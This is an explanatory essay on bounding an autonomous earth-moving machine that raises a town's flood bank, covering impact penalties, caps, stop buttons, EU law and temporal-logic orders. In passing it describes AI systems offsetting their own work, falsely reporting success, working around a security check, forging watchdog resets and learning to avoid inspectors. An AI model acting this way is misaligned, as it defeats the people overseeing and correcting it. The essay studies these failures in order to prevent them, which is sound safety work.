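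*Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* assumes that people write the decision procedure by hand, which rules out a single trained network that turns camera images directly into movements. It also leaves open how to stop an agent from causing another agent to maximise. In spring 2024, the project was working with simulations in simple test environments. Its 2024 planning method requires known probabilities for every result, which nobody has for an embankment in the rain. However, the project's early experiments suggest that an agent could learn approximate values for a single quantity.

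### Charging for side effects

An impact measure penalizes the machine for changing its surroundings in general, so the council doesn't have to list every field, footpath and buried cable that needs protection.

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) measures how easily the agent could get from one state to another. If the quickest route from state *x* to state *s* takes *N* steps, the reachability is

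*R*(*x*; *s*) = *γ*<sup>*N*</sup>,

where *γ* is slightly less than 1. (If the number of steps is uncertain, the formula uses the highest average value that any policy achieves.) The penalty compares the current state *x* with a baseline state *b* and averages the losses over all states:

(1/|*S*|) Σ max(0, *R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*)).

The original 2 m bank can serve as both the baseline and one of the states *s*. At 200 m³ a day, digging a 3 m bank back down to 2 m takes 13 days, so with *γ* = 0.99 per day the machine has lost 0.12 of its ability to reach that state. From a 4 m bank, the job takes 30 days and the loss is 0.26. The measure therefore penalises the metre that the council ordered almost as much as the unwanted metre. If *γ* were 1, a machine that could eventually dig the soil out again would receive no penalty for either.

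*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) instead measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary goals, which need not resemble what people really want. Let *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) be the best score the agent could still expect on auxiliary goal *i* after action *a*, and let *a*<sub>0</sub> be doing nothing. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, write the resulting reward as

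*R*(*a*) − *λ* Σ|*Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*) − *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>0</sub>)| / Σ *Q*<sub>*i*</sub>(*a*<sub>0</sub>).

Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, delivering soil to another site and growing crops in the neighbour's field, and each has a value of 100 if the machine does nothing. Placing a 10 m³ load changes the values to 99 and 100, which gives a penalty of 0.005 before multiplying by *λ*. Digging up the field changes them to 110 and 60, which gives a penalty of 0.25. The formula counts the gain in soil delivery as well as the loss of crops, so it also penalises the machine for becoming more capable.

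If every load has the same penalty, and the machine again receives 1 for a bank at least 3 m high with a survey error of 10 cm, the results are:

| *λ* | Charge per load | What the machine does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 | Never starts, because 260 loads cost 1.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | Stops at about 3.25 m |
| 0.001 | 0.000005 | Stops at about 3.4 m |

The penalty affects the barrier's height in the same way as a penalty on each unit of soil used. Its advantage is that it also protects the field, as long as *λ* is high enough. At *λ* = 0.1, the penalty for digging up the field is 0.025, while a machine whose barrier is already 3.25 m high can gain only about 0.006 more.

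Overman and Bayati list three limits of the original method. It requires the best achievable score for every auxiliary goal, it has no principled way to choose *λ*, and it gives no guarantee about how often harm will occur. Their own method adjusts *λ* during use to control the long-run rate of bad outcomes. This approach suits software that does thousands of similar tasks better than a town that builds one flood bank.

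Another gap, noted in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), is that the method protects the agent's own options. If a tracked excavator digs a trench across the footpath, it can still cross, so the penalty hardly changes, even though the trench stops a person with a pushchair. The paper also describes work by Saisubramanian and colleagues in which an agent learns a penalty from people's feedback and may give up a limited amount of task performance to reduce harm. Residents could teach the machine about the footpath this way, but only after someone had complained.

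#### Compared with what?

Every impact measure needs a baseline, and choosing one for a flood barrier is unusually hard. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) compares three baselines.

If the baseline is the starting state, the penalty covers any change since the machine arrived, even one it didn't cause. If the river shifts its course or a farmer ploughs a field, the machine has an incentive to reverse the change.

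The inaction baseline avoids this by comparing the world with how it would have been if the machine had never acted. But if a flood then comes, the comparison is with a flooded town. Attainable utility preservation penalizes gains as well as losses, so the dry streets count as a large impact, which the machine can reduce by cutting a gap in the bank. Researchers call this offsetting. The standard example is a gridworld, a simple simulation on a board of squares, where an agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt. The vase would have smashed at the end of the belt if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

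The council's wording can make offsetting easier. If the order is "raise it to 3 m", the machine earns its reward once the crest passes the test, and can then dig the bank back down to 2 m. The order "have it at 3 m" prevents this, but brings back the yearly visits to top up the crest.

The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The machine is penalized once for each change and never for doing nothing, and it gains nothing by undoing its work. But it also has no incentive to fix a problem from an earlier step. For example, if it blocked a drain on Monday, Tuesday's baseline includes the blocked drain, so leaving it blocked incurs no penalty.

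A penalty that counts only losses suits a barrier better. Relative reachability doesn't penalise the machine for keeping houses dry, but it does if displaced water makes a neighbour's land unusable. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly subtracts a penalty for the rate of harm compared with a reference action. But any bank that moves water will cause some loss, and a measure that treats all states as equally important doesn't show whether ten dry streets justify one wet field, so people have to decide that.

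*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* reported early gridworld tests in which agents completed their tasks while avoiding damage that their rewards didn't penalize. In 2020 Turner and colleagues extended the method to SafeLife, a set of larger and more varied puzzle worlds, and found that preserving an agent's ability to achieve a single randomly generated goal could avoid many side effects. Like the tests by Carey and Metoyer, these took place in simulation, without the ground conditions or nearby residents of a real building site.

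### Asking the council

Doing nothing isn't always a safe baseline when water is rising. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes Kosoy's 2021 proposal to compare an agent instead with one that always hands the decision to a human. A machine that is uncertain what people want may have its own reason to hand decisions over.

Suppose the bank has reached 3 m and the machine gives a probability *p* that the council would like another 10 cm. If it would, the extra height is worth 10,000 euros to the council. If it wouldn't, the extra height is a loss of 8,000 euros. Asking takes 200 euros of staff time, and the machine's goal is to do whatever is best for the council. Its expected results are:

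- 0 if it stops;
- 10,000*p* − 8,000(1 − *p*) if it builds without asking;
- 10,000*p* − 200 if it asks and follows a correct answer.

At *p* = 0.3, building without asking loses 2,600 euros on average, while asking gains 2,800. Asking is the best choice when *p* is between 2% and 97.5%. The machine stops without asking below that range and builds without asking above it. "The Off-Switch Game" (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) makes a related argument that a machine unsure of its goal has a reason to let a person switch it off.

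This makes the machine stop only if the answer is "no" and the answer is good. If officials give the wrong answer more than about a third of the time, a machine at *p* = 0.3 does better to stop without asking. If nobody answers at night, the machine needs a separate rule for what to do while it waits. The council's answer may also ignore the people across the river. If the machine's goal includes no penalty for asking, the council could get a question for every load.

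Learning removes the uncertainty that makes the machine ask. Suppose it asks before each load and, after *n* approvals in a row, estimates the chance of another as (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), a standard rule for repeated trials. If the 97.5% threshold applies, the machine stops asking after 39 approvals. The town's order for a 3 m bank takes 260 loads, and the council has good reason to approve them all. Even if the machine asked about every one, it would then be more than 99% sure of a "yes" to load 261 and would place it without asking.

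The mistake is to treat load 261 like the first 260. A cautious learner would detect that it had no example of the council's answer for a finished bank. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* favours a "pessimistic" imitator, which asks for help when it can't be confident that a trusted person would take an action. Roughly, it avoids anything that the person *might* never do. The drawback is that somebody may always have to be available to answer. This is a modest burden for the town if the machine asks only when the crest passes 3 m, but a heavy one if it treats every change in the weather or the soil as unfamiliar.

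## Which limits outside the goal would stop the machine anyway?

A machine that estimates a 99% chance that the council wants load 261 will place it unless something other than its goal prevents this. If the soil yard releases only 260 loads, the machine stops, whatever its estimate. The same limit would stop a maximiser, a machine with a stuck sensor, or one that has lost half its order. But because the limit doesn't depend on the goal, it can also end the work before the bank is finished.

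### Budget caps

A budget cap is a fixed limit on material, energy, time or area that ends the work whether or not the machine has met its goal. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) proposes caps for software agents and describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000. The team that deployed the system had set no budget or stopping condition.

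An Agent Contract gives each resource *i*, such as money or computing time, a budget *b*<sub>*i*</sub> and tracks the amount used, *c*<sub>*i*</sub>. The work ends when *c*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *b*<sub>*i*</sub> for any single resource. It also ends when the time limit passes, somebody cancels the contract or the agent hits an error it can't recover from. Separate budgets are stricter than putting a price on each resource, because an agent can't make up for using too much soil by saving fuel.

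Suppose the council allows 3,000 m³ of soil and 20 days. A machine that ignored the 3 m target and placed 200 m³ a day would reach the soil limit after 15 days, with the barrier at 3.13 m. With only the time limit, it could place 4,000 m³ and reach 3.44 m.

The same cap can leave the bank unfinished. If a flood washes away a little over a fifth of the new soil, as on the Kikuchi River, the machine loses about 560 m³ and reaches the cap 160 m³ short of finishing. If it has been finishing one stretch at a time, 12 m of the bank is still at the old height of 2 m.

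A contract also needs a careful definition of success. Ye and Tan give each condition a weight and count the contract as fulfilled when the weights of the conditions met reach a threshold. If the council gave height a weight of 0.6, compaction 0.2 and clear drains 0.2, with a threshold of 0.8, a bank that was tall enough and had clear drains would pass even if its soil was loose. Under their rules, if the last load both completes the bank and uses up the soil, the conditions for "fulfilled" and "violated" hold at the same moment, and the programmer has to decide which to check first.

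#### Fuel, soil and land

An excavator that runs out of fuel stays where it is, which could be beside a rising river, whereas a software agent that exhausts its budget usually ends. Ye and Tan distinguish hard limits, which end the work at once, from soft ones, which let a system wind down. An excavator needs both for fuel. If it burns 20 litres an hour and takes three hours to close up its work and drive to the depot, it has to stop building when it has 60 litres left.

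In one respect, soil is easier to control than computing: a gate at the yard can count a load before it leaves, whereas Ye and Tan note that nobody knows exactly how much text a language model will process until it has done so. But the council has to specify whether it measures the volume loose or compacted. If soil takes up a quarter more room loose than compacted, the raise needs 3,250 m³ as measured in the trucks, and a cap of 3,000 m³ would stop the machine with only 2,400 m³ of compacted soil in place.

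The machine does not use up land with each load, so a limit on the area it occupies would not prevent all damage. It could dig up a field and refill the hole, destroying the crops without occupying any more land. The council therefore needs a map of permitted ground as well as a limit in square metres. A strip 15 m wide would also limit the barrier's height to 3 m, but only if the machine keeps the same crest width and side slope. With steeper sides, it could build higher on the same strip.

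### Complete, blocked or out of budget

A bank can stop growing because it is finished, because the machine can't continue or because it has reached a limit, and the council has to respond differently to each. *openJiuwen* (2026), a paper from a team at Huawei, keeps these outcomes apart in software that runs coding agents. After each round of work, an evaluator *Φ* returns "continue", "complete" or "blocked". A separate flag *g* changes from 0 to 1 when the agent reaches a hard limit on attempts, time or resources. The task stops at

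*T* = the first time at which *Φ* ≠ continue or *g* = 1.

Suppose the town's receiver is stuck at 2.90 m. The evaluator keeps returning "continue" until the soil cap ends the work at 3.13 m. A report of "limit reached" would prompt somebody to check the receiver, while "stopped" could equally mean that the bank is finished or that it has a 12 m gap.

*openJiuwen* lets the agent, a separate evaluator, or a combination of the two judge whether the task is complete. The separate evaluator seems safer, given how often the models in the household tests falsely reported success. The Huawei team's system scored well on two programming benchmarks, but the team did not test this stopping rule on its own, so the scores don't show how much it helped.

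Limits also have to cover time when the machine is idle. *FAOPs* (Shanghooshabad, 2026) presents a format for the written procedures that companies give to AI agents. No procedure may call itself, directly or through another procedure. Because this rule doesn't limit how long the work takes, the format adds time and cost limits for loops, outside calls and waits. TERMES also lacks a limit on duration, since the arrows on its map never form a loop but the robots still circulate indefinitely. At the embankment, a machine could idle for a week waiting for a soil delivery.

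These limits guarantee that the procedure will end, but the bank may still be too low when it does, so the council also needs a plan for an unfinished bank.

### What enforces each limit?

Writing a limit into the planner's instructions is the simplest way to set one, but also the weakest. Ye and Tan cite a finding from research on TALE, a method for giving language models a reasoning budget, that models often exceeded tight budgets. A planner can also forget a limit during a long job or work around it, as OpenAI's agent did with a security check.

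A separate device can stop the machine even if the planner has lost the limit or doesn't act on it. The device might be a small controller that closes a valve in the hydraulic line. It would have its own position receiver and no network connection through which the planner could change its settings. Suppose the planner and the device each fail on one job in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on one job in 10,000. If they share a faulty receiver, both can fail on the same one job in 100, and the device adds almost no protection.

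| Limit | What enforces it | What it fails to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Metered supply | A yard gate or supplier that releases a fixed amount | Soil that the machine digs up elsewhere |
| Geofence, a boundary drawn on a digital map | A controller that stops the machine at the boundary | A bucket that reaches across the line |
| Height limit | A controller that stops a machine standing above a set height | An excavator that builds from the ground |
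| Watchdog timer | A circuit that cuts the power unless a signal resets it in time | Software that runs normally but builds too much |
| Emergency stop | A person who presses a button | Overrun that nobody notices |

A metered supply works best with manufactured pieces. The rice-bag robot could not make more bags once it had used its thirty, but an excavator can dig more soil from a neighbour's field or the foot of the flood bank. The council therefore has to combine the meter with a geofence. If the planner has a purchasing account, it also needs a spending limit enforced by the bank or the supplier.

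The reach of an excavator's arm doesn't limit the height of the bank if the machine can build a ramp and drive up. A geofence that keeps the excavator off the bank would restore the limit. A roller has to drive on the crest, so the height of its wheels is a good measure of the height of the bank.

Watchdog timers normally detect frozen software. A healthy program resets the timer every second or so, even while it builds a fourth metre. The council could instead have an official reset the timer by turning a key at the depot every morning, so that a forgotten machine stops within a day. A reset by email would be weaker because a planner with access to messages might send one itself.

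From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will require most machinery to have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. It must stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing the button must not restart the machine. The regulation treats the emergency stop as a backup to other safeguards, which is sensible here because someone nearby has to notice the problem and press the button.

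### Inspection before each layer

In construction, a hold point is a stage at which work must wait until an inspector releases it. On the town's bank, a hold point before each layer would let the inspector find loose soil before the machine buries it. A survey of the finished crest would not detect that soil.

Raising the bank from the ground up in 20 cm layers takes fifteen layers of 136 to 264 m³ each, at roughly one layer a day. If each inspection takes half a day, the fifteen inspections add about a week to a 13-day job. The council could save time by inspecting every third layer, at the risk of having to dig out more soil when the inspector finds a fault.

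A sixteenth layer would need a sixteenth release from the inspector, so the machine can't build past 3 m by itself. But an inspector who has approved fifteen good layers may approve another out of habit, much as the learning machine stopped asking after a long run of approvals. A form with exactly fifteen numbered spaces would at least make the extra layer look odd.

If nobody answers, the machine should treat that as a refusal, because otherwise the hold point is only a delay. But it can't wait indefinitely with the engine running and fresh soil exposed to rain. After an hour, say, it could call a second official, and after three hours it could compact the loose soil and park. If each official answers 90% of the time and their absences are independent, at least one answers 99% of the time. But a storm that takes down the phone network would make both unreachable at once, when the question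 is most likely to be urgent.

### What European law and ISO 17757 require

Regulation 2023/1230 seems to prohibit overrun. Annex III, which contains the safety requirements, covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Their control systems must not cause them to act beyond their "defined task and movement space". Heute's *Mähroboter*, an Austrian news article, explains the rule with the example of a robot lawnmower that learns as it works but must not start mowing the pavement too.

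The lawnmower example concerns the movement space, which is easy to draw on a map. The defined task is harder to delimit. If the manufacturer defines the excavator's task as "building earth embankments", adding a fourth metre is within that task. The rule would help the council only if the definition included the 3 m limit for this job.

It is also unclear whether the rule covers a machine that learned in the factory and no longer changes, because the regulation's list of definitions doesn't include "self-evolving". The safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so they would cover an extra metre of barrier that could collapse on a footpath, but probably not one that only wastes the council's money.

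Other parts of Annex III also support separate limits. Manufacturers must prevent a machine from changing its own settings or rules, including while it is learning, if the change could create a hazard. People must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe. According to the European Parliament's summary, a third party has to assess safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. A simple cut-off switch would not fall into that category, so manufacturers have a practical reason to keep the cut-off simple.

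The rules for AI in machinery are still changing. In July 2026 the European Union amended its Machinery Regulation so that the main requirements for high-risk AI in machines will come from machinery law instead of the AI Act. The European Commission must write these requirements, which have to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an explanation from a French body that monitors occupational risks, confirms that the regulation still takes effect in January 2027 and adds that the effect of the change will depend on what the Commission writes. Machines that reached the market lawfully under the older directive before January 2027 can remain on sale, so the town could easily hire one designed under that directive.

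ISO 17757 is the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines. The second edition, ISO's *Earth-moving machinery and mining* (2019), was reviewed and confirmed in 2024. It covers the machines' hardware and software and the systems and infrastructure around them. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 17757 does not apply to remote control, which has its own standard, or to machines that automate only a specific function. ISO 19014 deals with how reliable a safety control has to be, which matters for a geofence or height cut-off because the council would be relying on it after the planner had already failed. Genorma's *Earth-moving machinery* lists a draft of the first part of ISO 19014, on which voting closed in April 2024.

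### What if the river is rising?

The main objection to all these limits is that stopping can do more harm than continuing. Suppose the machine reaches its soil cap while a 12 m stretch of the barrier is only 2 m high, and the river rises to 2.5 m. The usual formula for flow over a broad weir gives about 7 m³ of water per second over that stretch, and the flow would erode the soil on both sides of it. The council would much rather the machine exceeded its cap by 160 m³.

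European law could make this problem worse. Under Annex III, an autonomous mobile machine that needs remote supervision must not operate when its supervisory function is inactive, so a storm that cut the connection could stop every machine on the bank. The supervisor may use the function only to start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position and state, and so couldn't use it to steer an excavator towards the gap. These commands must also work only when the supervisor can see the area, directly or through a device such as a camera, and heavy rain could block the view.

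Rather than remove the limits, it is better to define a safe state before work starts and organise the job so that the machine is never far from it. In the safe state for the town, the machine would be parked above the flood line with its bucket on the ground. The bank would be compacted, with its drains open and no point lower than before the work began. The machine would also have sent somebody the height and location of the lowest point.

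The order of work makes a large difference. If the machine builds in full-length layers and runs out of soil 160 m³ short, the lowest point is 2.6 m instead of 2 m, so a river at 2.5 m stays out. The council could also keep 200 m³ of soil, enough to close the 12 m gap, in a locked yard for a person to release in an emergency. If the machine could declare the emergency itself, a maximiser would have a reason to declare one whenever more soil would further its goal.

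Somebody then has to take over. Suppose the machine needs four hours to reach the safe state, and a crew with sandbags needs six hours to arrive and set up. If the crew sets out only after the machine has parked, the machine has to start closing up ten hours before the flood is due. Calling the crew as soon as the machine starts closing up cuts the lead time to six hours, but people and driverless machines may then have to share the site.

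This reply is convincing for a slow river with a good forecast and a crew on call. It is much weaker in a flash flood with two hours' warning, or when the machine has just cut through the old bank to replace a drain, because the machine may then be unable to reach a safe state. The council could forbid such cuts in the flood season, or authorise the machine in advance to close an open cut to the bank's original height and then stop. The second option allows some work after the normal limit, but only at the cut and only up to that height.

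### Stopping a group with no central controller

A stop button on one machine doesn't stop a team like TERMES, in which no robot controls the others. When machines are designed to work together, Annex III requires their stop controls to stop related equipment as well if its continued operation could be dangerous. This is simple when cables or a control room connect the machines, but robots that respond only to the structure can't receive a stop command unless the designer adds a way to send it.

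Closing the supply still stops the work, but with a delay. If thirteen trucks are each carrying 10 m³ when the yard shuts, they can add 130 m³, almost as much as the bank's top layer. A radio message is faster but may not reach a truck behind the bank. The designer can avoid this by reversing the signal, so that a transmitter broadcasts "continue" every minute and each truck stops if it receives nothing for ten minutes. A truck out of range then stops unnecessarily, which is inconvenient but safer than carrying on.

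A group also needs a rule for sharing its budget. Ye and Tan require that the budgets an agent passes on add up to no more than its own. If thirteen trucks each receive a copy of the town's order for 260 loads, they can deliver 3,380 between them. Giving each truck 20 loads keeps the total at 260 without any communication. But if one truck breaks down halfway through its share, the bank is ten loads short, and the others cannot use the rest of its allowance. A shared counter would solve this, but it would need a network and become a kind of central controller.

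The order in which machines stop can matter too. If the trucks stop first, an excavator in the pit just builds up a pile. But an excavator preparing the foot of the bank may keep digging after the trucks stop bringing new soil, and weaken the bank. This excavator therefore needs to stop when deliveries do, even if nobody sends it a message.

### Does a machine learn to avoid being stopped?

Stopping a machine that learns from experience can change how it behaves later. Suppose an inspector often stops the town's machine when it works near the footpath. If each stop lowers the machine's score, it may learn to work where the inspector doesn't go.

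Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They treat an interruption as people temporarily choosing the agent's actions for it, and ask whether the agent still learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it. The answer depends on the learning rule. Two common rules estimate the value of an action from the reward *r* that follows and the value *Q* of the next action *a*′ in the new state *s*′:

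- Sarsa uses *r* + *γQ*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action that actually comes next and *γ* is a discount on later rewards.
- Q-learning uses *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the best action available, whatever happens next.

Suppose driving to the footpath earns nothing, working there is worth 10, and being stopped is worth 0. The inspector stops the machine half the time, and future rewards are not discounted. Sarsa averages the two outcomes and values the drive at 5, so the machine prefers a hidden corner of the site worth 7. Q-learning keeps the value at 10, so the machine goes back to the footpath. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible in this sense, given enough exploration, and that a simple change to Sarsa gives it the same property.

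This removes one way a machine could learn to avoid inspectors, but it also means the machine doesn't learn from being stopped. If the inspector was protecting walkers, the machine will keep returning to the footpath until somebody adds that danger to its goal or its geofence. The proof also concerns learning by trial and error, but a planner that predicts a stop, and predicts that it would lower the chance of finishing the bank, has a reason to avoid it the first time. Its stop button should therefore be somewhere the planner can't interfere with it.

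## What would a complete order to a flood-barrier machine say?

A stop button and a limit on soil help protect the town when the machine's order goes wrong, but the order still has to define when the work ends. "Raise the embankment to 3 m" leaves out the deadline, the upper limit, repairs, ramps and what the machine should do if it can't finish. Engineers who want a robot to follow such conditions exactly can write them in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must be true and when.

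### Deadlines in temporal logic

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- F *φ*, "eventually": the condition *φ* holds at some moment from now on.
- G *φ*, "always": *φ* holds at every moment from now on.
- *φ* U *ψ*, "until": *ψ* holds at some moment, and *φ* holds at every moment before it.

A subscript limits an operator to a period, so F<sub>[0,48]</sub> means "at some moment in the next 48 hours". In signal temporal logic (STL), the conditions can concern measured quantities, such as the height *h* of the lowest point on the crest. "Raise the bank to 3 m within 48 hours" becomes

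F<sub>[0,48]</sub>(*h* ≥ 3).

This order is impossible, though the formula doesn't show it. At 200 m³ a day, the machine could raise the whole bank only from 2 m to 2.18 m in that time.

"Keep the bank at 3 m until the flood warning ends" becomes

(*h* ≥ 3) U (warning over).

This "until" also requires the warning to end eventually. If the authorities forget to cancel the warning, the machine fails the order however well it maintains the bank. A weaker "until" drops that requirement, but then the machine may have to work forever.

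Combining the two orders is easy to get wrong. The council might write F<sub>[0,48]</sub>((*h* ≥ 3) U (warning over)). If the warning ends after 30 hours, the "until" part is true at that moment whatever the height, so a machine that left the bank at 2 m would satisfy the formula. The council has to require the height separately:

F<sub>[0,48]</sub>((*h* ≥ 3) and ((*h* ≥ 3) U (warning over))).

A 5 m bank also satisfies this, so the order needs an upper limit, G(*h* ≤ 3.1). It must also require the work to end, F G (parked), which means the machine stays parked permanently from some point on.

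### Can a language model write the formula?

Few council officials can write such formulas, so researchers have tried using language models to translate plain-language orders. In *ReasonSTL*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested translating requirements with units and deadlines, like those in the town's order, into STL. For example, "within half an hour" has to become 1,800 seconds, and "10,000 ft" 3,048 m. When people checked 100 translations from English by each of three systems, the best two, Claude Opus 4.7 and a small model that Ye and colleagues had trained for the task, got 53% right.

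General models invented operators, made conversion errors or confused signals. The small model had more trouble with phrases such as "rises above", which can describe either a state or the moment of crossing a threshold. If "stop when the crest rises above 3 m" refers only to the moment of crossing, a receiver that is off at that moment misses it, and the machine continues.

Newer models do better on orders without measurements. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) used linear temporal logic, which has no built-in quantities or clock times. The translator it introduces is small enough to run on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer.

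| Type of order | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Schön and colleagues' translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands involving places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested conditions of a form absent from the translator's training data | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
| Mine-rover commands built from eleven families of patterns | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

The small translator answers fixed questions, such as whether the robot must avoid a place, and assembles the formula from the answers. The formula is always valid but sometimes wrong. All three systems did best on the mine rover, where a fixed set of patterns covers every command. This suggests that the council should fill in a form with blanks for the height and deadline rather than write the order in its own words. Even at 97.2% accuracy, about one order in 36 would be wrong.

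Agreement between a model's repeated translations is weak evidence that they are correct. In *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 got 48% of its STL translations wrong after seeing twenty examples. Even when its repeated translations agreed, 37.5% were wrong. Wang and colleagues therefore had a model turn each formula back into plain language and another model compare the result with the original instruction. They used both this comparison and the agreement between translations to decide whether to accept or withhold the formula.

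The system accepted formulas for about 35% of instructions when wrong accepted formulas were limited to 10% of all instructions. Under that limit, up to 29% of the accepted formulas could still be wrong. Some errors were unavoidable because the benchmark paired 114 instructions with conflicting reference formulas.

The council could test a formula on invented histories instead. In one, the bank reaches 3.05 m and the machine parks. In another, the bank reaches 5 m. In a third, it stays at 2 m until the warning ends. The faulty formula above accepts all three, and an official can see that this is wrong without knowing formal logic.

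### A score that rewards extra height

Even a correctly translated formula can cause overrun if a controller uses its STL score as a goal. A plain true-or-false answer doesn't distinguish a bank that barely passes from one with a comfortable margin. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, therefore defined a robustness score based on the signed distance from the boundary between passing and failing. The distance is positive on the passing side and negative on the failing side. For "height at least 3 m", it gives

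*ρ* = *h* − 3.

A bank 3.2 m high scores 0.2, so its height could change by anything less than 20 cm without failing the condition. In *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, Donzé and Maler (2010) developed further measures of how far, in space and time, a system's behaviour is from satisfying or violating a formula.

This score is a useful measure of safety margin, but as a goal it rewards every additional centimetre. *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2023) illustrates the definition with "signal minus 3", where a signal of 5 scores 2. For the town, a signal of 5 would be a 5 m bank, which takes 13,000 m³ of soil in total. Adding a deadline doesn't help. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (2020) gives the score for "eventually" as the maximum over the period, so a controller that maximised the score would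 keep building until the deadline.

Researchers use the score as a goal. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases a learning system's reward on robustness, and maximising the expected reward is equivalent to maximising the expected final robustness minus a safety penalty. This works well if more margin is always better, as it may be for a drone's distance from a wall, but extra height on a flood bank uses more soil and land.

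A common adjustment maps the score to a fixed range. *Learning Model Checking and the Kernel Trick for Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) uses tanh, which keeps scores between −1 and 1. The town's score would be 0.76 at 4 m and 0.96 at 5 m, so the fifth metre would still earn a reward, but a smaller one than the fourth.

With a true cap, the score stops rising once the bank reaches a chosen height. If the score is the smaller of *h* − 3 and 0.1, a bank at 3.1 m scores the same as one at 5 m. *Learning Performance Bounds for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) notes that a bounded score still meets the definition of robustness. But the capped score doesn't favor the lower bank, and if the machine's estimate of the height is uncertain, adding soil still slightly raises the expected score.

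An upper bound on height keeps the machine from building higher than needed. *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) defines the score for two conditions joined by "and" as the lower of their separate scores. The score for "at least 3 m and at most 3.1 m" is therefore the smaller of *h* − 3 and 3.1 − *h*, which is highest at 3.05 m and falls to −0.9 at 4 m. A machine maximising this score might waste time trimming a bank from 3.07 to 3.05 m, but it would not add a fourth metre. The range must be wide enough to allow for error in the survey equipment. If the standard error is 10 cm, a reading of 3.05 m gives only a 38% chance that the true height is within the range.

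The council could also tell the machine to use as little soil as possible while keeping *h* − 3 at or above 0.05. The machine would then build to 3.05 m, because a higher bank would take more soil. This seems the best basis for the order because nobody has to decide how much soil a centimetre of safety is worth. The upper bound can remain as a separate limit.

### The order

The order below keeps the council's figure of 3 m and assumes that the caps, hold points and cut-offs outside the machine's goal are also in place.

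1. Raise the crest to 3.05 m along all 200 m within 20 days, in full-length layers. Do not let any point exceed 3.10 m.
2. Use as little soil as this allows, and never more than 3,000 m³ after compaction, or 3,750 m³ loose.
3. Only load, carry, spread and compact soil, survey the crest up to twice a day, report and park, apart from the ramp work below. Stay on the haul road, at the ramp and within the mapped strip, which is 15.4 m wide. Ask the duty engineer before doing anything else.
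4. If necessary, build one access ramp at the marked place on the town side. It may be 4 m wide and contain up to 40 m³ of the soil allowed in clause 2.
5. When the crest reaches 3.05 m, park and ask the council's surveyor to check it. The building phase ends when the surveyor finds every point between 3.00 and 3.10 m and approves the compaction.
6. If a flood warning is in force, maintain the bank until the warning ends, for at most 30 days. Start a repair when two daily surveys in a row show the same point below 2.90 m, and stop at 3.00 m. Use at most 100 m³ a day and 1,000 m³ in total.
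7. Then remove the ramp within two days, drive to the depot and switch off. Do no further work without a new order.
8. Call the duty engineer if the target becomes unreachable, the height readings disagree with the soil count, repairs aren't keeping up with losses, or the forecast peak rises above 3 m.

The extra 5 cm in clause 1 allows for the settlement that lowered the crest from 3.00 to 2.95 m over a summer. It brings the total to 2,751 m³ of soil, or 14 days' work. The mapped strip is 15.4 m wide to match the width of the base at 3.10 m.

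Clause 3 is a list of permitted actions because nobody can list every unwanted one. It rules out buying a second receiver, guarding the bank or stockpiling soil without the council having to set a penalty for each. But the machine will sometimes have to ask before doing something harmless, such as moving a fallen branch.

The ramp in clause 4 is for a machine that can climb slopes only half as steep as the bank's sides. A ramp that reaches the crest takes about 37 m³ of soil. It stays until maintenance is over so that the machine can reach the crest to repair it. The machine should take soil only from outside the bank's planned surface, and the surveyor should check afterwards that the machine hasn't cut into the side.

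The surveyor in clause 5 should use an optical level and a fixed reference mark. A second satellite receiver would be less independent, since a bad correction signal could cause errors in both receivers. The surveyor shouldn't work for the contractor, who may want to finish early or sell more soil. If the crest fails the survey, the machine may correct it twice, and after that a person decides what to do. Without that limit, a disagreement between the machine's receiver and the level could keep the machine working indefinitely.

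### Repairs with a beginning and an end

The gap between 2.90 and 3.00 m in clause 6 prevents survey errors from starting unnecessary repairs. Suppose the crest is at exactly 3.00 m, and the machine takes 200 readings a day with independent errors of 3 cm. If any reading below 3.00 m triggered a repair, the machine would start repairs every day. With a threshold of 2.90 m, there is an 8% chance each day that at least one reading falls below it, or about one false alarm every 12 days. Requiring a low reading at the same point two days in a row reduces the daily chance to about 1 in 27,000.

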